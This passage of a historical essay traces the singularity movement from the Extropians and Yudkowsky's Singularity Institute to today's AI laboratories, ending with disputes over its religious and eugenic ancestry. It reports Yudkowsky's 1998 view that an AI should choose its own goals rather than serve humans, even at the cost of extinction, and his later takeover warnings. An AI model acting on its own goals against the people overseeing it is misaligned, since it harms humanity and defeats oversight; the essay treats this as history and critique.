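Time horizons do not show what caused the improvement. METR looked for the cause in a separate study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right,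 most of that gain did not turn into faster progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary.

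## Records of the movement: from the Extropians to the AI laboratories

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to calculate when machines would overtake people. Others who took the prospect seriously founded clubs, wrote declarations and raised money. Their magazines, email archives and tax filings let a historian work out who met whom, what they said they believed, and when, sometimes to the minute. None of this is evidence that a singularity will happen, since a movement can form just as easily around a false forecast.

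### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, as Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. More also wrote the group's principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, which arises without planning, as in a market, reflected the group's libertarian politics. More later replaced it with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control. People could accept these principles without believing in a singularity.

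Bostrom, who took part in the movement he describes, thinks the institute's email list was perhaps more important than its conferences. Many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He names Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Hal Finney and Alexander Chislenko among the more thoughtful regulars, and admits that the quality of the posts varied widely.

Mark Plus, another Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. By that definition, many Extropians were not Singularitarians.

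### A surge or a singularity?

The comments that Hanson collected on Vinge's idea in 1998 show how far the group disagreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 18 or 19, was the most confident. He listed as a fact that every intelligent species goes through a singularity unless it dies out first, although nobody has observed another intelligent species. The novelist David Brin also thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading, so humanity needed a rapid growth in wisdom to survive. Brin was treating a reason to want a singularity as a reason to expect one, a step Medawar had already objected to in Teilhard de Chardin.

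Max More, the founder of the Extropians, wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He had no doubt that people would build machines as intelligent as themselves, but he saw no reason why these machines should quickly produce far more intelligent ones, since human researchers had the same intelligence and had not managed to do so. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and people's cooperation. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much gain in productivity.

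Chislenko questioned the habit of extrapolating from growth curves. He wrote that people had first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and that each had slowed down. Now they were plotting computer memory and speed. He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case because, unlike population, it has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

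Michael Lorrey, who joined the discussion on the email list, thought a singularity would never arrive. He compared it to a horizon that moves as the observer moves (Lorrey, 1998). As people grow more capable, they can understand more of the future, so the part they can't understand stays ahead of them. His argument applies only to people who keep up, and he expected that many would not.

In the essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a model of economic growth since 10,000 BC to estimate that the world might switch to a much faster kind of growth in roughly another century and a half.

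These comments are a poor guide to how common each view was. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Frank Tipler, Francis Heylighen, Gregory Stock and Eric Drexler, but none of them commented. Yudkowsky later named Moravec and Drexler as believers in a strong singularity. Hanson asked in reply whether they all meant the same thing by it, and why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis.

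### The World Transhumanist Association

In early 1998, Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views. They wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups.

It began with two documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and a longer list of questions and answers that Bostrom produced after more than fifty people had commented on drafts. The Declaration, which did not mention a singularity, predicted that technology would radically change the human condition, including ageing and the limits of human and artificial minds. It claimed that people have a moral right to extend their abilities if they wish, and it advocated the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones.

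By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, but this figure doesn't show how many people expected a singularity. Bostrom wrote that some transhumanists thought one was likely, while others thought AI would probably never cause any very sudden change. He gave no numbers for either group.

### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to turn the singularity from a forecast into a cause people worked for. In a 1998 message to the Extropians, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described finding a book of Vinge's stories in the library. On page 47 he read that the creation of greater intelligence would bring history to a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

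In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, argued on the Extropians' list that once computers do the research, each doubling of computing power takes half as long as the last, so computing power becomes infinite within four years. Solomonoff had sketched the same argument in 1985. Hanson replied on 17 November that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that the claim about doubling needed a more detailed argument.

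The next day Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" on the list. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Two years later, Yudkowsky said that the passage on doubling was only meant to illustrate explosive growth, and that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He gave up that argument because of the objection but kept the conclusion.

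A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than one revised in 2000. The announcement is therefore better evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 1996 than the text now in circulation.

"My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a 1998 comment for Robin Hanson. He argued that if some things are truly good, a superintelligence would be better than people at discovering and achieving them. If it exterminated humanity, he thought, it would have reasons that people would accept if they were clever enough to understand them. He admitted that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality is not a matter of truth, but he chose to act on the possibility that it is.

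For the same reason, he thought it was a very bad idea to give an AI fixed goals, such as serving humans, and wanted it to work out its own goals.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he added that his dedication would hardly change whether the probability of survival or extinction was 0% or 90%. He saw this as an advantage because it let him consider every argument calmly. But arguments about the danger cannot affect someone's plan if even a 90% chance of extinction would not change it.

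### From believers to activists

Yudkowsky then set out to build a movement. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, he recalled that he asked Mark Plus for "ownership of the word" Singularitarian and got it. In April 1999, he announced a separate mailing list for Singularitarians and approved each subscriber himself.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles*, a creed, though he denied that it was one. *The Singularitarian Principles* defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end" (Yudkowsky, 2000), so believing that the singularity would happen was no longer enough. The other requirements were that the singularity come about through technology, not magic, and that Singularitarians want it for everyone, not just for themselves.

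In the principles, he also argued for building superintelligence quickly. He thought somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he preferred a superintelligence because it could have a conscience. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to lead to a very short worldwide war, so AI had to come first. He added that delay would let more people die, since 150,000 die every day. He nevertheless opposed banning nanotechnology, because he thought a ban would leave it to rogue states and terrorists and make a ban on AI more likely.

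The argument about deaths can also support delay. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, which was 0.9% of the world's population in 2000. Even if a friendly superintelligence would end death, delaying it by a year would save more of the people then alive than would die in that year, provided the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Whether haste saves lives depends on how dangerous the machine is, and in 2000 he had no way of measuring that.

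Yudkowsky's dates for the Singularity kept changing. In 1998 his T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target, not a prediction. On the day he published the principles, he also released "The Plan to Singularity", which proposed reaching it through open-source AI, with a target of 2010. A version of "Staring into the Singularity" quoted by the blogger Papworth calculates the date as 2021 and adds that Yudkowsky would like to do it sooner.

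By September 2000 the Singularitarians were discussing a vote on what to call themselves. When someone on the Extropians' list proposed "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. But he had written the definition and controlled the list.

### The Singularity Institute changes its purpose

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When it became a tax-exempt charity the next spring, Yudkowsky announced that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. His announcement appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

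Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the missions that the institute gave in its tax filings:

| Years | Mission, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AI and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
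| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

The institute's goal moved from building the machine to making sure that it does no harm, although the 2013 mission still allowed the institute to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary". The charity evaluator GiveWell noticed the new emphasis. Its 2010 post *Singularity Summit* described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI.

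In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had changed his mind. By his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Read the Sequences), the change was slow. In 2001 he was admitting that a bad outcome was more and more probable, but he never said that he had been wrong and kept finding new justifications for the same plan.

According to a later summary of the essay, he finally saw his mistake through the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers events towards a particular target. Natural selection, for example, has produced both eyes and parasites because it favours whatever reproduces, whether or not it is good. Similarly, making a chess program stronger doesn't lead it to evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. His old plan had relied on the machine finding a good goal for itself, but a superintelligence of this kind could have any goal, as the orthogonality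 thesis holds.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the change to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last realization in 2003. Documents from the time support this retrospective account. In the April 2001 revision of the principles, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be kind, and that matters had become "a bit more complicated". The same revision still recommends creating the singularity as fast as possible.

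The Extropians were becoming more cautious at about the same time. In early 2001 More wrote that they had at first mostly pointed out the good possibilities, "partly because *someone* has to", and that they were now examining the risks more deeply. He remained an optimist and did not apologize for it.

### Summits, investors and DeepMind

Peter Thiel, a wealthy co-founder of PayPal, began supporting the institute in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched up to $100,000 of donations. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, and it held one every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York.

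The 2010 Summit had the largest consequences. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at it and used the occasion to meet Thiel. Thiel became one of the first investors in DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg already knew the institute's ideas. An account in his name commented on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), one of the essays about the change of mind.

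Other people also linked the institute to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to match $125,000 of donations to it in the winter of 2010–11. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a funding round for Anthropic. In 2011 he discussed the institute's work with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Timelines records that Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was on their first call. Amodei had therefore heard of the institute by then, though his presence does not show that he agreed with it. Karnofsky did not agree with it, and in May 2012 he published his reasons for not recommending it to donors.

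Sam Altman supplied better evidence of influence in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky helped bring about two of the companies most likely to build the machines he came to fear.

Meanwhile the institute gave up the word "singularity". In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded Singularity University, a business that taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-changing technology. It opened the next year at a NASA research centre in California. In December 2012 it bought the Summit from the institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. That April the institute announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

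Yudkowsky explained on his website that the term "singularity" had acquired "unsavory connotations", and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. In 1996, however, he had written that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". He had been complaining about the word since at least March 2000. In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, he traced its meaning from a function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in understanding, and back to infinities.

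### The word in 2025 and 2026

The heads of AI companies then took up the word. In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side". In June he published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he announced that the takeoff had started. He forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He also wrote that AI was already speeding up AI research, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement.

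The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first of these forecasts. But Altman's singularity is more gradual than Vinge's. He wrote that it "happens bit by bit" and that wonders soon become routine. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, whereas Vinge had predicted the end of the human era. Altman's version is closer to Lorrey's horizon, which recedes as people approach it. It is also hard to test, because a change that never feels abrupt to those living through it could be declared under way at almost any time. Altman has a commercial interest in declaring it, since OpenAI needs investors to fund its future work.

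In February 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity. In January 2026, he wrote that we had entered it.

Dario Amodei avoids the term "singularity". In an essay of October 2024 he rejected the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because even a very intelligent machine has to wait for experiments, hardware and people. He still thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Max More gave much the same reasons in 1998 for expecting a surge rather than a singularity, though there is no sign that Amodei took them from him.

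Some critics think even a surge is unlikely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work. Their argument is more about how AI is used than how it is invented, so rapid progress in the laboratories would not refute it.

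In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to stop its development. In 2000 Yudkowsky had rejected bans on dangerous technology because he thought rogue states would ignore them. He now argues that governments must enforce the ban on every country, by military force if necessary.

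## Who had read whom: citations, debts and rival histories

The movement's records show who joined a club or mailing list, but rarely whose books the members had read. Popular histories fill the gap by tracing influence, usually from Henry Adams or Teilhard de Chardin to Ray Kurzweil. Reference lists and the writers' own accounts support only some of these links.

### Adams, Stent and Stine

In *Philosophy and the Singularity*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart says that Adams was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity and that Adams's law of acceleration prefigures Kurzweil's. But Ulam did not mention Adams when he wrote of an "essential singularity", and Vinge did not include him among the 30 sources of his 1993 paper. Fisher and Severini point out that most accounts of the movement overlook Adams, as one would expect if its founders had never read him.

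Vinge cited another account of accelerating history, *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. According to Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors who reviewed the book, Stent argued that progress had been speeding up for many millennia, but that people noticed only when it became fast enough to see within a lifetime. He expected progress to reach its limit within a few decades, because security and comfort would remove people's will to master the world. Vinge used the book to describe a future without superhuman minds, and noted that Stent had named transhuman intelligence as a development that would upset his projections.

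Stent's ending resembles the stationary period that Adams had considered, so Adams's ideas may have reached Vinge indirectly, through Stent, but neither reviewer mentions Adams. Adams's idea can also support Stent's conclusion rather than Vinge's. Discover's *The Final Frontier* uses it to argue that science may advance fastest just before it reaches its limits.

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer, is more likely than Adams to have influenced Vinge. In May 1961 the magazine *Analog* published Stine's essay "Science Fiction is too Conservative", which used trend curves to argue that something big would happen early in the twenty-first century. Vinge was 16 then, and *Analog* published one of his stories less than five years later. Vinge's 1993 paper lists a later Stine article from *Analog*, but not this essay.

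### Three routes from Teilhard

Steinhart's *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008) argues that Teilhard influenced transhumanists, many of whom use his framework without knowing where it came from. Teilhard's ideas could have reached them through Julian Huxley, cosmology, or his own books.

Huxley acknowledged his debt to Teilhard, but later debts are hard to trace. Max More said he coined the modern sense of "transhumanism" independently in 1990. If so, Huxley's essay used the movement's name earlier but did not supply its founding ideas.

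The cosmological route begins with *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. According to Krüger, they saw analogies with Teilhard's work and equated the final moment of the universe with his Omega Point. They also proposed a Final Anthropic Principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must appear in the universe and will then never die out.

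Their theory requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse. Life spreads through space and runs its computers on the energy of the collapse. If these computers do a billion calculations in the first half of the time remaining, another billion in half of what is then left, and so on, the number of calculations has no limit even though the time does. Solomonoff's argument about ever shorter doublings works the same way.

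In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which appears to rule out the collapse. Tipler had also defended the Final Anthropic Principle by arguing that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct than ugly ones. Steinhart calls this argument very weak.

Vinge cited Barrow and Tipler's book, but only on how long the universe might last. Steinhart finds their ideas in Moravec's books, and Krüger writes that Kurzweil adopted Tipler's picture of intelligence filling the universe and bringing about God. Kurzweil's version is more cautious than Tipler's. In a passage Steinhart quotes, Kurzweil says that evolution moves towards our conception of God, "albeit never reaching this ideal".

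Bostrom wrote in 2005 that the line of thought from Teilhard through Tipler had not caught on among transhumanists or scientists. Steinhart's findings are compatible with this. Few transhumanists adopted the Omega Point as a doctrine, but Kurzweil, the most widely read writer on the subject, kept its outline.

Some people also knew Teilhard's work directly. Valentin Turchin chose a book title as a tribute to him, so Teilhard's influence reached the global-brain writers independently of Tipler. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, the novelist David Brin wrote that some people remained "big fans" of Teilhard's vision of everyone combining into a single godlike being, and he mentioned Tipler in the next sentence. By then, someone discussing the singularity could expect readers to recognize both names.

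Steinhart's own paper strengthened the link between Teilhard and transhumanism. A few weeks after it appeared, the transhumanist Giulio Prisco praised it in *Teilhard and Transhumanism* (2009) and repeated its claim that Teilhard was almost surely the first to discuss a technological singularity. Transhumanists who cite Teilhard after 2008 may have learned about him from Steinhart, long after they had formed their own ideas.

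The paper also makes Teilhard sound more like Kurzweil than he does in his own books. Steinhart sorts Teilhard's history of the universe into Kurzweil's six epochs and replaces "consciousness" with "computation" throughout. He says openly that he is offering a transhumanist reading. But because he introduced some of the resemblance himself, it cannot be evidence that Kurzweil's scheme came from Teilhard.

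The theologian Ilia Delio rejects this reading. In a passage quoted by P2P Foundation, she says that Teilhard wanted to deepen the whole biological process of life, not to go beyond biological limits through technology. She is right that this was his main aim, but he also hoped that people would control heredity and produce "an artificially provoked neo-life", which is close to what transhumanists want.

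### Kurzweil, More and the global-brain writers

Krüger's claim that Kurzweil argued from cybernetic theory has some support. Minsky taught Kurzweil at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became his mentor. The timeline in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists Wiener's *Cybernetics* under 1948, so he knew of Wiener's work. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes amplifying feedback, but by the time he wrote, any engineering student would have known the concept.

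The evidence that More had read Wiener is weaker. The Extropians' name recalls Wiener's picture of life as a struggle against entropy, but "entropy" comes from nineteenth-century physics, and More could have found the word without reading Wiener. He credited Bacon and quoted Nietzsche instead. His wife, Natasha Vita-More, cites specific pages of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so More probably knew the book.

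At least one Extropian, Robin Hanson, knew of the global-brain writers, since he sent invitations to Francis Heylighen and Gregory Stock in 1998. Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, later chaired Humanity+, the name the World Transhumanist Association adopted in 2008. These connections do not show that either group took ideas from the other. A historian could test whether they did by searching the Extropians' email archive for Turchin's term "metasystem transition" and checking who used it first.

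The table grades these links by the best evidence for each.

| Link | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Adams to Vinge | Similar claims about acceleration | Resemblance alone |
| Stine to Vinge | Both wrote for *Analog* | Probable reading |
| Stent to Vinge | Vinge says what he took from him | Explicit acknowledgment |
| Teilhard to Huxley | Huxley's own account | Explicit acknowledgment |
| Teilhard to Barrow and Tipler | They use his Omega Point | Explicit acknowledgment |
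| Tipler to Kurzweil | Close match in ideas, published earlier | Probable reading |
| Cybernetics to Kurzweil | Minsky taught him | Documented contact |
| Cybernetics to More | His wife cites Wiener | Probable reading |
| Global-brain writers and Extropians | Hanson's invitations and Goertzel's two roles | Documented contact |

### Enlightenment or end times

Bostrom traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Renaissance and Enlightenment. He quotes Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 described man as the free shaper of his own being, and the French philosopher Condorcet, who asked whether medicine might extend life without definite limit. Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived later to see how America had turned out. Bostrom plays down Nietzsche, whose "overman" sounds transhumanist, because Nietzsche meant personal growth in exceptional individuals,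 not technology. He thinks the movement has at least as much in common with the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche.

Most of these links are resemblances too. Bostrom also had a reason to prefer Condorcet and Mill to Nietzsche as ancestors, because they are more respectable and he had co-founded an association that wanted academic respectability.

Krüger instead uses Condorcet to argue that Enlightenment thinkers turned the Christian history of salvation into a law of progress, and that this law already included acceleration. The historian Edward Gibbon, for example, wrote of progress "infinitely slow in the beginning" that then increases "with redoubled velocity". Krüger cites the German scholar Ernst Benz, who found the same sense of acceleration in Christian expectations of the end of the world. On this view, the humanists in Bostrom's history had inherited a religious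 pattern, so the two histories are less opposed than they look.

Krüger also compares the singularity directly with Christian prophecy. Both promise an escape from death and describe signs that come before the end. But he notes that the Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can see past the singularity. The singularity would also make immortality available to everyone alive, while Christian salvation traditionally depends on God's judgment. Unitarian Universalists believe in salvation for all, and Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian, but Krüger warns against making much of this because other advocates of the singularity reach the same conclusion without that upbringing.

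He is less careful about the American idea of the frontier. He points out that Kurzweil's date of 2045 falls exactly a century after *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report by the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush. But Kurzweil chose 2045 by comparing the power of computers and brains, so the hundred-year gap is probably a coincidence.

The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn makes a stronger claim about religion in a 2017 essay republished by the Oxford Martin School, calling transhumanist theories "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. She had attended a Bible school that taught history as a series of stages leading to Christ's return. After losing her faith, she read Kurzweil and found that he also divided history into epochs. In a later book, quoted in The Marginalian (2023), she calls her interest in him "a kind of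 transference" that let her keep thinking about the same theological problems.

O'Gieblyn's evidence begins with an 1814 translation of Dante that uses "transhuman" to describe how a body changes as it rises to heaven. It continues with Roger Bacon, a medieval friar who sought an elixir of life, and Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. She says Teilhard carried Fedorov's theory into the twentieth century, but gives no evidence that he had read Fedorov. She also says Teilhard expected an "intelligence explosion", a phrase Good published ten years after Teilhard's death.

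One of O'Gieblyn's best observations counts against a direct link between Christian theology and transhumanism. Early Christians argued about whether the body or only the soul would rise again, and transhumanists now argue about whether to preserve the body or upload the mind. She finds it ironic that transhumanists debate this as though they were the first to consider it. But if they had taken their ideas from theology, they would probably have known its arguments. Anyone who hopes to survive death has to ask what survives, so the two groups could have reached the same question separately.

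In an interview published by The Nation (2024), O'Gieblyn traced the movement itself to West Coast futurists of the 1980s and 1990s who kept in touch through mailing lists. This fits the records of the Extropians and does not conflict with her essay, since people can start a new group around much older hopes.

### An inherited view of history

Fisher and Severini focus more on what today's forecasters inherited than on who came first. They call people who expect AI to remake society soon "transformationalists". In their account, these people share a belief in exponential progress that comes from Vinge and Kurzweil, even when they avoid the word "singularity".

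Fisher and Severini's clearest examples come from technology executives. Sam Altman has written of "Moore's Law for everything". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, distances himself from the singularity in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but Fisher and Severini find the same appeal to exponential growth and inevitability in his argument.

Bostrom's debt to Vinge and Kurzweil is harder to judge. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he rejected their arguments about timing and used surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini reply that the old assumptions may have returned through the surveys. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organizers had run, and people who already took human-level AI seriously were more likely to answer.

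Bostrom's respondents typically gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds by about 2061, which suggests that Bostrom's sample did lean towards early dates. But the broader group also expected such machines within the century, so selection explains the early dates better than it explains the belief that they would come.

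### The eugenics dispute

*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, gives a different history. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics and share members, funders and a utopian aim. In their account, the first eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and a second wave, from the late twentieth century, hoped to do so through genetic engineering and parents' choices. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and argue that the race to build human-level AI carries on its aims.

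The early part of this line is well documented. Huxley, who named transhumanism, belonged to Britain's Eugenics Society, and Teilhard called for "a nobly human form of eugenics". Bostrom's 2005 history describes the forced sterilization of some 64,000 Americans and the murders committed by the Nazis. It introduces Huxley a few paragraphs later and mentions his work for UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund, but never his support for eugenics.

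The link from Huxley to the modern movement is weaker, since More said he reached the term "transhumanism" independently. Critics have better evidence in what some members wrote. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' list, Bostrom, an influential member, claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023. The message does not show how widely others agreed with him.

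James Hughes, a sociologist and long-standing officer of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh criticized the acronym in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), published after Torres had begun to use the term but before the paper came out. They objected that it lumps together people with conflicting politics and ignores transhumanists on the left. The writer Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint about the paper in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), arguing that the groups overlap but do not form a single ideology.

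These replies are right about the disagreements. The Extropians began as libertarians, Bostrom and Pearce founded their association for people of all political views, and Yudkowsky now wants to ban the machines that Altman is trying to build. But groups that disagree can still share assumptions, and the records confirm that many people moved between these groups. The acronym is more useful for describing a social network than for predicting what any one member believes.

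Defenders also reply that the old eugenicists used force, whereas transhumanists want people to choose for themselves. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents should select the child likely to have the best life, but that others may only persuade them to do so. This is an important difference, though it does not remove every danger. If most parents chose to avoid having children with a particular disability, governments might spend less on helping the people who still had it. That objection does not depend on Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society.

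### Choosing ancestors and judging by them

Histories like these are prone to choosing precursors because their ideas sound alike. Steinhart's list of early singularity thinkers begins with the German philosopher Hegel, who described spirit rising to absolute knowledge. Steinhart can include Hegel because he defines the singularity broadly, saying it is often the point at which "positivity becomes maximal". Almost any hopeful philosophy of history would fit that definition.

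Similar ideas are also bound to turn up by chance. Suppose that 1,000 authors wrote about progress before 1950, and that each had a 1% chance of describing something like the singularity without influencing anyone. A historian who searched all their books would find about ten apparent precursors. Dickerson raised the same problem in his review of Stent's book, borrowing a comparison from the Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, who said that history is like a thick fish stew from which each historian takes what he needs, and that readers forget what he left in the pot. Essays such as Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, which pairs Teilhard with Kurzweil, make a better case that two men were alike than that one learned from the other.

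The other fault is to judge an idea by its origins. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. Most astronomers accepted it after 1965, when two radio astronomers reported detecting radiation left over from the early universe. Lemaître's religion had no bearing on that evidence. Similarly, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical method of regression, which scientists of every political view now use.

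Neither Bostrom's Enlightenment philosophers nor Krüger's religious parallels show whether a forecast about AI is rational or true. Krüger says explicitly that he is not evaluating whether a singularity is technically possible, yet he concludes that it is "a cultural rather than a technological idea". This goes further than his method allows, since an idea can be both.

A forecaster's motives matter more than his intellectual ancestors, because they affect how far to trust his judgment. Krüger reports that in 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared predictions of when people would be able to live for ever. Almost all the forecasters expected it within their own lifetimes, when they would be around 70. This is a good reason to discount their dates, although it is little evidence of whether such technology is possible. Kurzweil's date for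 the singularity, 2045, fits the pattern less neatly, since he will be 97 by then. According to Krüger, a 2009 documentary showed him taking 150 vitamin pills a day in the hope of living to see it.
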